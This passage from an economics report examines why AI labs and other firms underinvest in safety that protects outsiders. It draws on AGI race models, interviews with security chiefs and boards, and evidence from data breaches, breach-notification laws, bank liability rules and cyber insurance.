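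Above a critical market size, firms race even though winning has a negative expected value. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the winner if there is no catastrophe, and that every firm loses 200 if there is one. At a 20% chance of catastrophe, winning is worth 80 − 40, or 40. If a crowded race raises the chance to 40%, winning is worth 60 − 80, or −20. But losing to a rival is worth −80, because the loser faces the same risk of catastrophe without any chance of the prize. Each firm would therefore prefer that nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, it would rather be the winner. Dziuda says in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

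This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while spending billions on the technology. It also gives them a selfish reason to support regulation, since a rule that slows all firms protects each one from its rivals.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more money or computing power always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on the danger reverses when the number of firms reaches the critical size. With only a few firms, more resources can make the race safer, because each firm has room to work on safety as well as speed. Limiting computing power could therefore increase the danger when there are few firms and reduce it when there are many.

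Gan models a race between three labs numerically, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating the engineering work of AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. A slower lab has more time to learn how to make its models safe but is less likely to win a commercial prize.

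If the labs chose a common pace, they would accept another month of delay whenever it reduced the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by more than r, the monthly rate at which they discount the future. A lab that decides alone accepts the delay only if the reduction, V, is at least:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N, the number of labs, multiplies r because each lab counts only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. That is 33 times the threshold the labs would use if they decided together.

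| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs race, each with 25% of compute on safety instead of 5% | 75% | 54% |
| One of three labs slows to the common pace | 35% at each of the other two | 57% |
| All three keep to the common pace | 0.06% | 6% |

The common pace is nearly a halt, stretching the 18 months to 69. Making every lab spend five times as much on safety achieves far less, partly because the labs use the added safety to go faster. If one lab slows down alone, it achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would.

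Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about what a single careful firm can do. In their model, if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, how rivals respond when one lab slows down slightly depends on the prize. With three labs, rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab has at stake apart from the prize, and speed up if it is worth less.

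The figures in the table depend on the assumed scenario. The 75% is a judgement, and Gan set κ so that three labs would race at the assumed pace, so the model is not evidence that real labs race this hard. If the risk at full speed were below about 12%, no value of κ would make the three labs race at that pace. The effect of adding labs also depends on how danger grows with their number. If each new lab adds a fixed danger, individual labs may slow down as the field grows, although total risk still rises in every case that Gan calculates.

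The calculation includes neither losses outside the labs nor the benefits that customers get from better models. The common pace is therefore best for the labs, but the public might want a slower or faster one.

### What extra safety research could achieve

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same scenario for a single lab with no rival that reacts to it. The lab starts with 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. A regulator can move compute into safety research within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth, and no new capability may arrive more than a year late.

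At this budget, a plan that takes the compute only from customers, and so leaves capability research at full speed, does almost as well as any that Gan tested. It spends relatively more on safety early, because knowledge gained early reduces every later danger. The plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the scenario with the lower starting risk.

The size of the improvement depends on how productive safety research is. Gan sets this productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, a figure that the AI Futures Project gave for a somewhat different policy. In the model, half of the lab's usual safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and doubling safety compute speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The main results also assume that safety knowledge stays useful as models grow stronger and that the danger ends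 after the 18 months. If old methods failed on new models, early spending would protect less.

A lab that needs compute for safety should sometimes take it from capability research as well as from customers. Taking it from capability research delays the day when the lab can turn research compute over to customers, and the loss from that delay depends on how much compute customers could use. Gan finds that capability research should also give up compute if customers would end up with less than about 64% of the total.

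In the model, a regulator imposes the plan and the lab has no interests of its own. A company that judged the plan by its private return would find it hard to justify, because its customers would get less service for 18 months and some would probably move to a rival that had not made cuts.

### Research and reputation that firms share

Much of what one lab learns about safety helps other labs once it publishes the results, a benefit known as a *spillover*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists spillovers and large upfront fixed costs among the reasons AI developers do too little safety research. Trout works for an AI underwriting company, so his conclusion that insurers could help suits his employer, but the argument about spillovers and fixed costs does not depend on insurance.

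A safety project that costs $10 million and saves each of five labs $3 million is worth $15 million to them in total, but no lab would pay for it alone. Even if new liability doubled each lab's saving to $6 million, the project would still cost more than any one lab would save. The labs would have to share the cost, perhaps through a mutual insurer. A lab could keep its findings secret to gain an advantage, but its rivals would then have to repeat the work or go without.

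Spillovers from capability research improve safety by weakening the incentive to race. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and this incentive would disappear. The labs would slow to a common pace without any rule on speed. Actual publication falls well short of this because labs release findings late and keep some private. Gan doesn't consider that foreign rivals would also read the published findings.

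AI developers also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania damaged trust in nuclear power, and Trout expects an AI equivalent to hurt the whole industry. In the airline model, a shared reputation corresponds to a high q. Suppose a firm's own protection is worth 100 when its rival is careful. If the rival is careless and has a 90% chance of causing an accident that ruins every firm's reputation, the same protection is worth only 10. Developers therefore have good reason to agree on standards and check on each other, but little reason to invest in safety before their rivals do.

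### When competition makes firms more careful

In Tsoy's model, competition improves safety because accidents cost firms money, and a firm that reduces them gains sales. For this to work, accidents must be common enough for firms to learn how to prevent them, and a firm must lose money when they happen, for example because customers leave or a regulator fines it. Trout likewise finds that markets add to the pressure from liability when a product harms its buyers, but do too little to prevent catastrophes that harm other people.

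Competition reduces safety in the race models because the reward goes to whoever is early, and safety work uses time or compute that the firm could have used to get there sooner. A catastrophe would also harm rivals, so a firm that holds back lowers its own chance of the reward to protect them as well as itself.

Competition can lead an AI developer to take more care over some risks and less over others. Competition for business clients may push it to fix unreliable code, while competition to release the next model pushes it to cut short its tests for dangerous capabilities. Clients would notice that the code had improved, but they might never learn that the tests were cut short.

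How much harm the race does depends heavily on the value of a head start, which Gan fitted rather than measured. In the main case, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. If κ, the parameter for the value of a lead, were half as large, the three labs would put 8% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49% instead of 75%. A lead is worth less where customers can easily switch to a better model that comes out later, so a lab loses less by taking time over safety.

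## What managers say about how they choose safeguards

The people who buy safeguards say they rarely compare, in numbers, the cost of a safeguard with the loss it prevents, although economic models assume that firms do. Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where researchers have interviewed chief information security officers (CISOs), who run a company's defences against hackers and data theft, and the boards that approve their budgets.

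### Priorities without a calculation

Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, nearly all chief information security officers and most at large organisations. Eleven worked in government and the rest in retail, finance, health care and other industries. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes and ended with the executive ranking the factors that drove spending and the methods used to set priorities.

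Only a few managers used anything like the return on security investment (ROSI). A minority, mainly in finance, had to put budget requests in such terms, but they gave the impression that their boards did not decide that way. A health care CISO called return on investment a "fallacy" in security because his department was a cost centre. Another did not want to tell his board that there was a 20% chance of a $20 million breach within five years, since he doubted that executives would find it persuasive. The Gordon-Loeb model, however, requires this kind of estimate, which here gives an expected loss of $4 million (20% of $20 million).

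One CISO in finance had a calculation he thought would persuade the business. He had tested software for flaws over nine months and concluded that finding them early saved $1–2 million, all of which went to his own firm. It was the first such argument he had come across in security.

When the executives ranked the drivers of their spending, perceived risk reduction and compliance with laws and industry rules came far ahead of everything else. Only one chose cost reduction, and few chose customers' requirements. To set priorities, they relied most on industry best practice and on frameworks, which are structured lists of risks or controls. Past attacks on their own firm came third and quantitative measures fourth. Most of those who chose quantitative measures ranked them last of their three choices.

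Eight years later, Ruth, Rivera and colleagues (2025) reported similar results in *Perfect is the Enemy of Good*, based on interviews with 16 current and former American security chiefs between June and September 2023. The chiefs wanted to quantify risk but could not. One listed many factors, then warned the interviewers not to think the process was more structured than it was, because the judgement of the firm's experts drove the decisions.

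In Moore and colleagues' ranking, gut feeling came near the bottom and copying peers came last. But "industry best practice" is largely what peers do, and the same executives said feedback from peers was the most useful information they had when choosing between products. People may describe a habit more respectably on a form than they would in conversation.

The two studies differ on how much customers matter. Ruth and colleagues found that customers' demands and compliance mattered more than earlier research had suggested. Their sample may explain part of this, since half of the 16 participants worked at technology companies, and business clients often write security requirements into their contracts. One company held no card numbers but still obtained a certificate under the payment card industry's security rules. Several customers wanted the certificate for their own audits, so having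 it made the company easier to buy from.

If managers rank risks by how badly each would hurt the company, they will neglect harm to outsiders much as they would if they calculated the company's private return on each safeguard.

### Where outside losses drop out

Twelve of the 16 security chiefs in Ruth and colleagues' study used a risk assessment framework such as a *risk register*, which typically lists each risk with its likelihood, its potential impact and the controls already in place. Whoever fills in the register has to decide whose losses count as impact.

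Moore and colleagues describe how one health care firm chose its safeguards. Outside auditors examined the firm's security, and the CISO brought in consultants to check the auditors' conclusions. He then entered every high and medium risk in a register, judging each by its likelihood over the next 18 months and its potential impact. A risk counted as high if it would substantially affect the firm's ability to meet its own objectives. He took the top 20 risks, considered how much risk the firm would accept and how much it would spend, and drew up a list of projects.

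Under that definition, harm to outsiders matters only if it gets in the way of the firm's objectives. A health care firm's objectives presumably include looking after its patients, so harm to them may well have counted. But suppose criminals could take over the firm's computers and use them to attack other companies. If the register multiplies likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5, a fairly likely outage with serious effects on the firm might score 3 × 4, or 12. An equally likely attack on other companies might score 3 × 1, or 3, whether the victims lost €10,000 or €10 million. The score therefore excludes the victims' losses before anyone considers what a safeguard would cost.

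The people Ruth and colleagues interviewed also described their main risks as harm to the business. Fourteen of the 16 named interruptions to operations, ten named damage to the brand or to customers' trust, and six named fines and other penalties. One said that fines mattered less than being unable to keep selling the product.

In the interviews for Learmount's *Beyond the Firewall*, managers also talk much more about the harm they might receive from suppliers than about the harm they might pass on to other firms. Learmount interviewed 23 security chiefs, executives, directors, regulators and other specialists. A risk officer at a financial group pointed out that if only 1% of its 3,000 suppliers had poor security, attackers would have 30 ways in. But a company is usually a supplier or customer of other firms too, and can pass harm on to them, just as a careless airline can pass a bomb to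 another airline in Kunreuther and Heal's model. Learmount notes that a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production for five weeks and disrupted 5,000 businesses in its supply chain.

### How fines and other pressures bring them back

One retailer in Moore and colleagues' study did calculate returns for some of its data. It held tens of thousands of credit card records, and exposing them could bring a $2 million fine on top of cleanup costs. It also held personal details in hundreds of thousands of other records. The CISO could put a value on both kinds of data, and he concluded that losing the personal details was a top threat. He didn't think calculating returns made sense everywhere. For encryption, for example, he argued from the risk alone.

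The fine makes the retailer count part of the cardholders' loss as its own, but the amount depends on the fine, not on what the cardholders lose. The retailer would count $2 million plus the cost of the clean-up whether a theft cost cardholders $100,000 or $10 million. Even a charge that doesn't match the loss can change what a firm buys. In the earlier example of two controls, the firm had to bear only 2.5% of the external loss for the filter against weapons requests to pay for itself.

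Data protection law has had a similar effect on some European companies. A privacy officer at a telecoms provider told Learmount that fines had led people to see breaches as a monetary risk, and that the company had merged its privacy and security budgets. Several security chiefs also worried about prosecution after recent American cases against people in their position. The threat of prison affects a manager even when the company could never pay for the harm. But one security chief now negotiates for liability insurance as part of the job offer, which moves some of the financial risk to someone else.

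In one of Learmount's cases, managers responded to the risk of harm to others without any mention of a fine. A healthcare trust rehearsed a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment. The exercise showed that losing the pathology service for two weeks could kill patients, which the chief executive said "changed the tone overnight". At a bank in the same study, the influential figure was the £30 million cost of an eight-hour halt in trading. Because treating patients is the trust's main task, we can't tell from this case whether its managers would have reacted as strongly to the deaths of people who weren't its patients.

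### Choosing from a checklist

Many firms choose safeguards from a control checklist, a list of the protections that a well-run organisation should have. Two of the best known are the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Some firms in Moore and colleagues' study used such lists unchanged, while others combined several or wrote their own.

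Nine of the 16 people Ruth and colleagues interviewed used a formal *maturity model*, which rates how fully a firm has put each recommended control in place. One scored the company on every subcategory of the NIST framework and combined the scores into an overall report. Another weighted each control by importance and completeness to produce a single risk score. The manager can then see the gaps and propose projects to fill them.

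Nobody has to estimate a loss in this process, so a checklist can lead a firm to buy a safeguard that would fail a return calculation. If the people who wrote the list included safeguards with the public in mind, outsiders could get some protection that the firm would never have chosen for its own sake. But firms that set their own weights can mark such a safeguard as unimportant, and firms that write their own lists can leave it out.

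Checklists also help managers get funding. Some security chiefs told Ruth and colleagues that they had more success when they pointed to gaps in a maturity model than when they discussed a risk register. Others led with a compliance requirement because nobody could question it. In one regulated company, senior leaders funded compliance and contractual duties first, and the CISO had to ask for additional money to manage other risks. A safeguard that protects outsiders is more likely to be funded there if a law or contract requires it.

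Managers who treat the list of safeguards as the goal may stop at the minimum. Five of Moore and colleagues' interviewees felt that senior management did not support them enough. Their firms had had no recent trouble from weak security and saw no need to do more than the rules required. The CISOs whom Moore and colleagues considered most effective tended not to base their funding requests mainly on compliance, and one tried to make it his last argument.

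A firm can also satisfy a list of required safeguards without becoming much safer. Half of Ruth and colleagues' interviewees thought compliance helped security or went along with it, and half thought it slowed security down or was not enough. One said that regulators punish a company for lacking a working process, not just for having a flaw, so he put processes ahead of individual fixes. The law requires US federal agencies to follow NIST guidelines. A federal chief information security officer told Moore and colleagues that his yearly inspection started in January and produced a report in November. He spent the following weeks planning how to correct the weaknesses, and by late January the inspectors were asking about his progress.

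Firms sometimes rank their risks but don't follow the ranking. One organisation in Moore and colleagues' study often ignored the ten highest risks that its framework produced and worked on the eleventh, because the team thought it was the most important. The CISO eventually wondered why they put so much effort into the framework. More generally, firms paid more attention to whether controls were in place than to whether losses fell. Moore and colleagues suspected that this made CISOs overconfident, which would explain why CISOs trusted their methods even though large breaches kept happening.

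### What boards decide

Security chiefs propose safeguards, but the board of directors oversees the company's risks and may set the security budget. For *Where Are We On Cyber?*, Opdenbusch, Hielscher and Sasse interviewed 18 directors, executives, security chiefs and consultants from some of the largest British companies in early 2021. They found that boards treated security almost entirely as a budget decision. Directors from outside the company were content as long as its managers said it was investing enough. Some avoided technical questions because they feared looking like novices. A board that looks only at total spending can tell no better than an outsider whether any of the money protects the public.

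*Inexpert Supervision*, by Lowry, Vance and Vance, draws on interviews with 20 directors, only five of whom had experience in cybersecurity, and 18 executives and consultants who worked with boards. Directors without that experience looked to regulators, professional bodies and other companies for guidance. Some mainly wanted to keep pace with their peers. One consultant said that boards acted mainly for compliance or because customers required it. Learmount's interviewees gave similar accounts. One security chief said that directors nodded at a chart of risks and asked only whether the company was green or red.

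Copying peers can keep a whole industry's protection for outsiders low. If every company based its initial budget only on the losses it would bear itself, a board that compared its spending with the average would find nothing wrong.

News of a breach at another company gets directors' attention. Most of the people Moore and colleagues interviewed in 2015 credited recent publicity for their boards' support, and many mentioned the breach at the health insurer Anthem. Eighty-eight percent said their budgets had grown. The directors in *Inexpert Supervision* likewise asked more questions after prominent attacks, though some interviewees said the interest faded. This kind of learning depends on people being able to name the victim. If nobody can trace a harm to the company whose product helped cause it, other boards have no news to react to.

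### How much the answers can bear

In a 2018 survey, Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, measured each firm's security spending as a share of its IT budget. That share can mislead, because a firm that spends 5% of €100 million buys more protection than one that spends 10% of €10 million. They tested statistically for factors that might explain the share, including the importance of security to the firm's internal controls (the checks that keep its accounts reliable), the largest loss the firm might suffer, and the hope of a competitive advantage. No variable measured losses to outsiders, so we can't learn from the survey how much weight firms gave them.

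A more recent survey also gave managers no obvious place to say that they thought of security as a duty to strangers. Tedeschi, Marzi and colleagues (2025) questioned 1,083 managers in Europe and the United States early that year for *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity*. The managers placed themselves on seven-point scales between opposites such as "necessary expense" and "worthy investment". About 42% chose points at the investment end, while 10% saw cyber defence purely as an expense. Around half thought that regulation had a positive influence on their business. The scales set security against cost, productivity and innovation, and the managers' comments concern downtime, reputation and customers' trust.

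Tedeschi and colleagues sometimes treat these opinions as evidence of how firms divide their spending. They write that large companies allocate more of their security money to "worthy investment" than small ones do, but managers reported only how they saw the spending. A manager can call security an excellent investment and still refuse to pay for it. One respondent called it very important, then added that it was a necessary cost and not always a priority.

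Managers also tend to rate their own companies' security spending more favourably than their peers'. In Moore and colleagues' study, 46% thought their own organisation spent about the right amount, but only 7% thought their peers did. 64% said their peers spent too little, and 29% said their peers spent in the wrong areas. Both judgements could be right if the interviewees worked at unusually careful firms. Otherwise, many of them overrated their own firms or underrated others. The sample was small, with at most 40 people answering, so 7% is no more than three people.

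*Inexpert Supervision* partly avoids this problem by asking security executives and consultants as well as directors. Most directors said they worked hard at overseeing security. Security executives and consultants thought the efforts of directors without expertise often lacked substance, and directors with expertise agreed. The experts had an interest too, because they could benefit if boards valued people like them more highly.

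The way researchers found their interviewees probably makes companies look more careful than they are. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored Moore and colleagues' study and supplied most of the names. Learmount's report was published with ISTARI, a cybersecurity firm whose chief executive wrote the foreword. In *Inexpert Supervision* and the studies by Ruth and colleagues and by Opdenbusch and colleagues, participants introduced the researchers to some of the other participants. Executives who neglect security are less likely to be in such networks or to accept an invitation. The companies in Opdenbusch and colleagues' study also reviewed the results first, which helped delay publication until 2025. Even so, Opdenbusch and colleagues trust such interviews more than the board surveys that consulting firms publish, because the consultants have services to sell and do not disclose their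 methods.

A sponsor's interest seems less likely to explain the finding that security chiefs seldom calculate returns. Different researchers have also found this in different countries. Interviews are good evidence of how managers set priorities and which arguments win them money, but weaker evidence of what caused the spending, because a manager may cite compliance as the reason for a purchase the firm would have made anyway.

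Managers' accounts are weakest as evidence about losses to outsiders. The questions that Moore and colleagues published cover threats to the company, the use of return calculations and support from management, but not harm to people outside the company. Some managers may have cared about such harm but had no occasion to mention it. The definition of risk in the health care firm's register is better evidence than the managers' silence, because the firm used that definition to decide which projects to propose.

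### From hackers to AI

Companies that deploy AI resemble the firms in these studies more closely than AI developers do. They buy technology from others, build it into their own work, and may make one person responsible for several kinds of risk. A security chief at an American technology company told Learmount that security, privacy, data, resilience and AI ethics had all become one person's responsibility. An AI safeguard would then probably go into the same risk register as other safeguards and compete with them for money. Companies have also had less time to collect records of losses from AI, so numerical estimates of an AI safeguard's return are likely to be even rarer.

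Security budgets may overstate how much deployers will spend to protect strangers. Ransomware interrupts a company's own operations, which was the harm that security chiefs mentioned most often, and defending against it protects customers and suppliers as a by-product. A filter that stops a company's chatbot from helping a stalker does not prevent such interruptions. However, if the public found out that the chatbot had advised a stalker, the company's reputation might suffer more than it would from a hack, because the company could not present itself as a victim.

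A checklist could make up for part of the difference. NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, covers harm to people, society and the environment as well as to the organisation. Its use is voluntary, and a deployer could apply this wider definition of harm or just copy the headings into a risk register that still measures impact by the company's own objectives.

Deployers also depend on what they can learn about their model provider. In Tsoy's model of AI supply chains, deployers do less safety work when the provider does more, which makes sense only if they can tell how much the provider has done. Learmount's interviewees had little confidence in the usual way of checking suppliers, which is to send each one a questionnaire. One called it "security theatre", and others said they could not see their suppliers' own suppliers.

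Some safeguards interfere with the work. A security chief in Ruth and colleagues' study wanted to stop customer support staff from looking at accounts unrelated to the case they were handling. But a single investigation might involve 500 accounts, some teams wanted access to everything, and he had concluded that the controls were never strong enough to prevent abuse. An AI agent that handled complaints would need similar access. Restricting that access would protect customers unrelated to the complaint, but it would slow the work the company bought the agent to do.

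## What breaches and changes in the law show about security spending

Security chiefs told interviewers that fines, lost sales and brand damage drove much of their spending. Company accounts, share prices and crime figures can show how large these losses are and whether firms behaved differently after a law increased them.

### What a breach costs the firm

In 2016 Sasha Romanosky, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, published a study of 12,000 cyber incidents that the data company Advisen had compiled for insurers. A typical breach cost the company about $200,000, roughly what a typical company spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of annual revenue, which Romanosky compared with the estimated 5% that businesses lose to fraud. He concluded that firms "lack a strong incentive" to invest more, according to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large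 Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016).

His figures covered bills that a firm could document, such as investigations, letters to customers, credit monitoring and lawsuits, but not damage to its reputation or share price. "We are not measuring any externalities," he said in eWeek's *RAND Insurance Payout Study Hints at Smaller Average Data Breaches*. A breach that cost a firm $200,000 could therefore have caused a small social loss or a large one that other people bore.

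Breaches have since become more expensive. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which uses the same collection of incidents, now under a new owner, found that the inflation-adjusted median loss rose from $190,000 in 2008 to $2.9 million in 2024. As a share of revenue, the median rose from 0.08% to 0.65%. Ransomware, whose median cost grew about twentyfold to $3.2 million, accounts for part of the increase. The median loss from accidental disclosures and misuse by insiders fell to $6,900, possibly because new disclosure rules made minor incidents public. Like Romanosky's, these figures mostly cover direct losses.

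The median loss from a security incident is a poor guide to what a firm should expect to lose. Between 2015 and 2024 the median was about $600,000, but a few enormous losses raised the mean to $14 million. Cyentia puts a typical firm's chance of an incident in any year at 9.3%, which gives an expected annual loss of $56,000 using the median and $1.3 million using the mean. The mean is too high for a small firm, since the largest losses fall on the largest companies. But a manager who uses the median to calculate the return on security spending will spend too little even to protect the firm itself, leaving aside any losses to outsiders.

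### What happens to share prices and profits

A lasting fall in the share price could make a breach expensive for shareholders even when the direct costs are small. In early studies, share price falls ranged from 2.7% on the first day to 4.7% over three days. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $270 million to $470 million, far more than the typical direct cost.

Later studies disagree about whether such falls are common or lasting. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) reviews the results. One study found that shares did as much as 15% to 18% worse than expected over the following year. Others found no significant reaction, or a recovery within days, and a few found that shares rose, perhaps because investors welcomed the security spending that followed.

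ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026) found that companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, underperformed the index's average company for a sustained period after incidents that affected at least 10,000 people. However, breached companies may differ from the average in size and industry. Abrardi, Comino and Grassini (2025) also point out in *The economics of cyber risk* that long-term effects are hard to isolate because so much else happens to a company in the meantime. This literature gives managers little reason to count on a lasting penalty from investors.

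Mutallimov and colleagues avoid the problem of investors' moods by looking at company accounts. They matched 338 incidents at American listed companies with companies of similar size and profitability in the same industry, then followed both groups from a year before disclosure to a year after. Three quarters after a data breach, liabilities had risen by about 13%, but there was no lasting fall in operating income. After a ransomware attack, companies did not borrow more, but their operating income dropped in the third and fourth quarters after the quarter of disclosure.

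Profits therefore fell after the kind of attack that mainly hurt the firm itself, whereas the theft of personal data mainly endangers the people whose data is stolen.

The 13% rise in liabilities is harder to attribute to the cost of the breach. For a company that owed $2 billion, it would be about $258 million. Cyentia's median loss for companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion is $1.8 million, and 95% of their losses are below $62 million. Another explanation is that companies that are expanding or buying other businesses may both borrow more and be easier to break into. Mutallimov and colleagues found no significant difference in trends before the incidents, which counts against this explanation, but they did not match companies on growth.

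### Private and total loss in the attack on Jaguar Land Rover

Learmount used the August 2025 attack on the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to illustrate harm to suppliers. Unusually, figures have been published for both the company and the wider economy. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that grades the severity of cyberattacks, estimated the loss to the UK at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The estimate covers lost output at JLR and its suppliers and disruption at dealerships, and depends heavily on how quickly production recovered.

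JLR's own share of that loss could be a tenth or more than half, depending on what one counts:

| JLR's own loss | What the figure covers | Share of the UK total |
|---|---|---|
| £196 million | Costs that JLR booked directly to the incident, July to September 2025 | 10% |
| About $350 million | Press estimate, set against a UK total of $2.5 billion | 14% |
| More than £950 million | Lost earnings as well as recovery costs | More than 50% |

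The lowest figure comes from JLR (2025), which reported the incident costs separately from its trading losses. The middle figure comes from InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *New York Times* investigation. Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR & Production Resilience* gives the highest share. This share best matches the idea of private loss, because a carmaker that builds no cars for five weeks loses far more than it spends repairing its computers.

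JLR's accounts are consistent with a loss of that size. Between July and September 2025 it lost £485 million before tax and exceptional items, compared with a profit of £398 million in the same months of 2024. In the next quarter it lost £310 million, compared with a profit of £523 million a year earlier, according to JLR (2026). The combined result for the six months was about £1.7 billion worse than a year earlier. For the full year, profit on the same measure fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million. But in its annual results JLR also blames American tariffs, a weak Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models, so the attack accounts for only part of the fall.

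The choice of figure matters for the theory because, in the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, underinvestment raised the total cost to society by only about 8% when the firm bore half of the social loss, but by about 82% when it bore a tenth. If JLR did bear more than half, it had strong reasons of its own to prevent even what the Cyber Monitoring Centre says appears to be the most damaging cyberattack in British history. JLR may still have underestimated the danger, but that would be a different mistake from ignoring its suppliers' losses.

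Retailers may bear an even larger share. The attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in spring 2025 together cost an estimated £270 million to £440 million. Marks & Spencer told investors it expected the attack to reduce its operating profit by about £300 million before insurance and other savings, which is at least two thirds of the combined total. Shoppers could go to another supermarket, while a small company that makes parts for one car model cannot sell them elsewhere.

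JLR bore some of the outside loss itself because it needed its suppliers to survive. It quickly set up a £500 million scheme that paid qualifying suppliers earlier than usual. This eased their cash shortage but did not make up for the orders they had lost. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion commercial loan to JLR, which moved some of the risk to taxpayers, although JLR had not drawn on the loan by the end of March 2026. If large employers come to expect such help, they have less reason to pay for protection themselves, which is a form of moral hazard.

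### Laws that made firms report breaches

Until 2003, an American company that lost its customers' personal data could usually keep quiet. The customers bore the cost of any identity theft without knowing where the thieves had found their details. California's breach-notification law took effect that July, and most other states had passed similar laws by 2009. These laws shifted part of the loss onto the company, which now had to pay for notification letters and face angry customers, reporters and lawyers.

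Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti tested the effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), using identity theft reports made to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Because states adopted their laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that had not, while allowing for permanent differences between states and for national trends. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. If breaches caused 35% of known identity thefts, the highest share they cite, the laws prevented about 2% of all identity theft.

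An earlier version of the study, with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant effect. An effect this small is also easy to confuse with the effects of other changes. In the same period, several states gave people the right to freeze their credit files, which makes it harder for a thief to open an account in someone else's name. The notification laws may also have worked by prompting customers to cancel cards or watch for strange transactions, which reduces identity theft even if the company spends nothing more on security. The study measured thefts rather than security budgets, so it cannot separate the effect of customers' precautions from that of company spending.

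Other biases, by contrast, make the laws look less effective than they were. A letter about a breach may prompt people to notice and report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide part of the improvement. The laws also protected people in states that had not passed them. When criminals obtained records from the data broker ChoicePoint, the company at first wrote only to about 35,000 Californians, but public anger led it to notify people across the country in 2005. Similarly, a national company that improves its security because of California's law protects customers in Texas too, which reduces the measured difference between the two states.

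Notification is also an imprecise way to charge a firm for harm. The cost of the letters depends on how many people receive them, regardless of whether the thieves took email addresses or complete medical histories. Many of the laws exempted encrypted data, which gave firms a reason to buy encryption even where another safeguard would have protected customers better.

### Who pays when a bank card is misused

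In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, described how banks in some countries passed losses to customers more directly. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible without access to the bank's computers.

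A British customer who disputed withdrawals could be prosecuted. In 1994 magistrates convicted John Munden, a police constable, of attempted fraud after he complained about withdrawals he said he had not made. He won his appeal two years later, after his building society had refused to let the defence's expert examine its systems.

According to Anderson, the European banks grew careless because they could blame their customers, and then suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. In an earlier paper, *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), he wrote that the American rules had encouraged banks to adopt safeguards such as video cameras. A camera helps a bank find out who made a withdrawal, which is worth paying for only if the bank loses money when it cannot tell.

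If Anderson was right, liability changed which safeguards the banks chose, and anyone comparing total budgets would have picked the wrong country as the safer one. But his evidence came from court cases, banks and security staff, and he did not publish a measured effect of liability on fraud. He compared so few countries that differences in policing, technology or the skill of local criminals could explain the pattern. Banks that blamed customers probably also recorded some thefts as customers' mistakes, but this would have made European fraud look smaller, so it cannot explain why Anderson found more fraud there.

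In October 2015 the card networks began to hold American shops liable for counterfeit-card fraud if the shops could not read the chip on a customer's card. Between 2008 and 2024 the median loss from a security incident at a retailer fell from $6.5 million to about $142,000, while losses in most other industries rose or held steady. Cyentia suspects that chip cards and the card industry's security rules limited how much usable data thieves could take from a shop. Those rules were older than the change in liability, so the fall cannot be credited to liability alone. Chips do not protect card numbers typed into a website, and some criminals moved to online fraud.

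### Whether cyber insurance made firms safer

The law had done little to improve security, and American officials hoped that insurers would do more. In 2015 the chair of a Senate subcommittee suggested that insurers could improve security by offering cover or lower premiums only to firms with good practices. Romanosky also favoured discounts for firms that took specified precautions. But he wrote in the 2016 study, quoted by OODA Loop, that there was "as of yet, no evidence" that insurance had led firms to improve their security, although more than 70 insurers were selling it.

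For most of the market's history, insurers gave applicants a questionnaire that asked little about their data and protections, and could check few of the answers. Romanosky and three colleagues later read policies that insurers had filed with state regulators and found that the price depended mainly on the company's size, and less on its particular safeguards. An insurer can scan a client's public websites for known weaknesses, but it cannot see from outside whether staff share passwords or the backups work.

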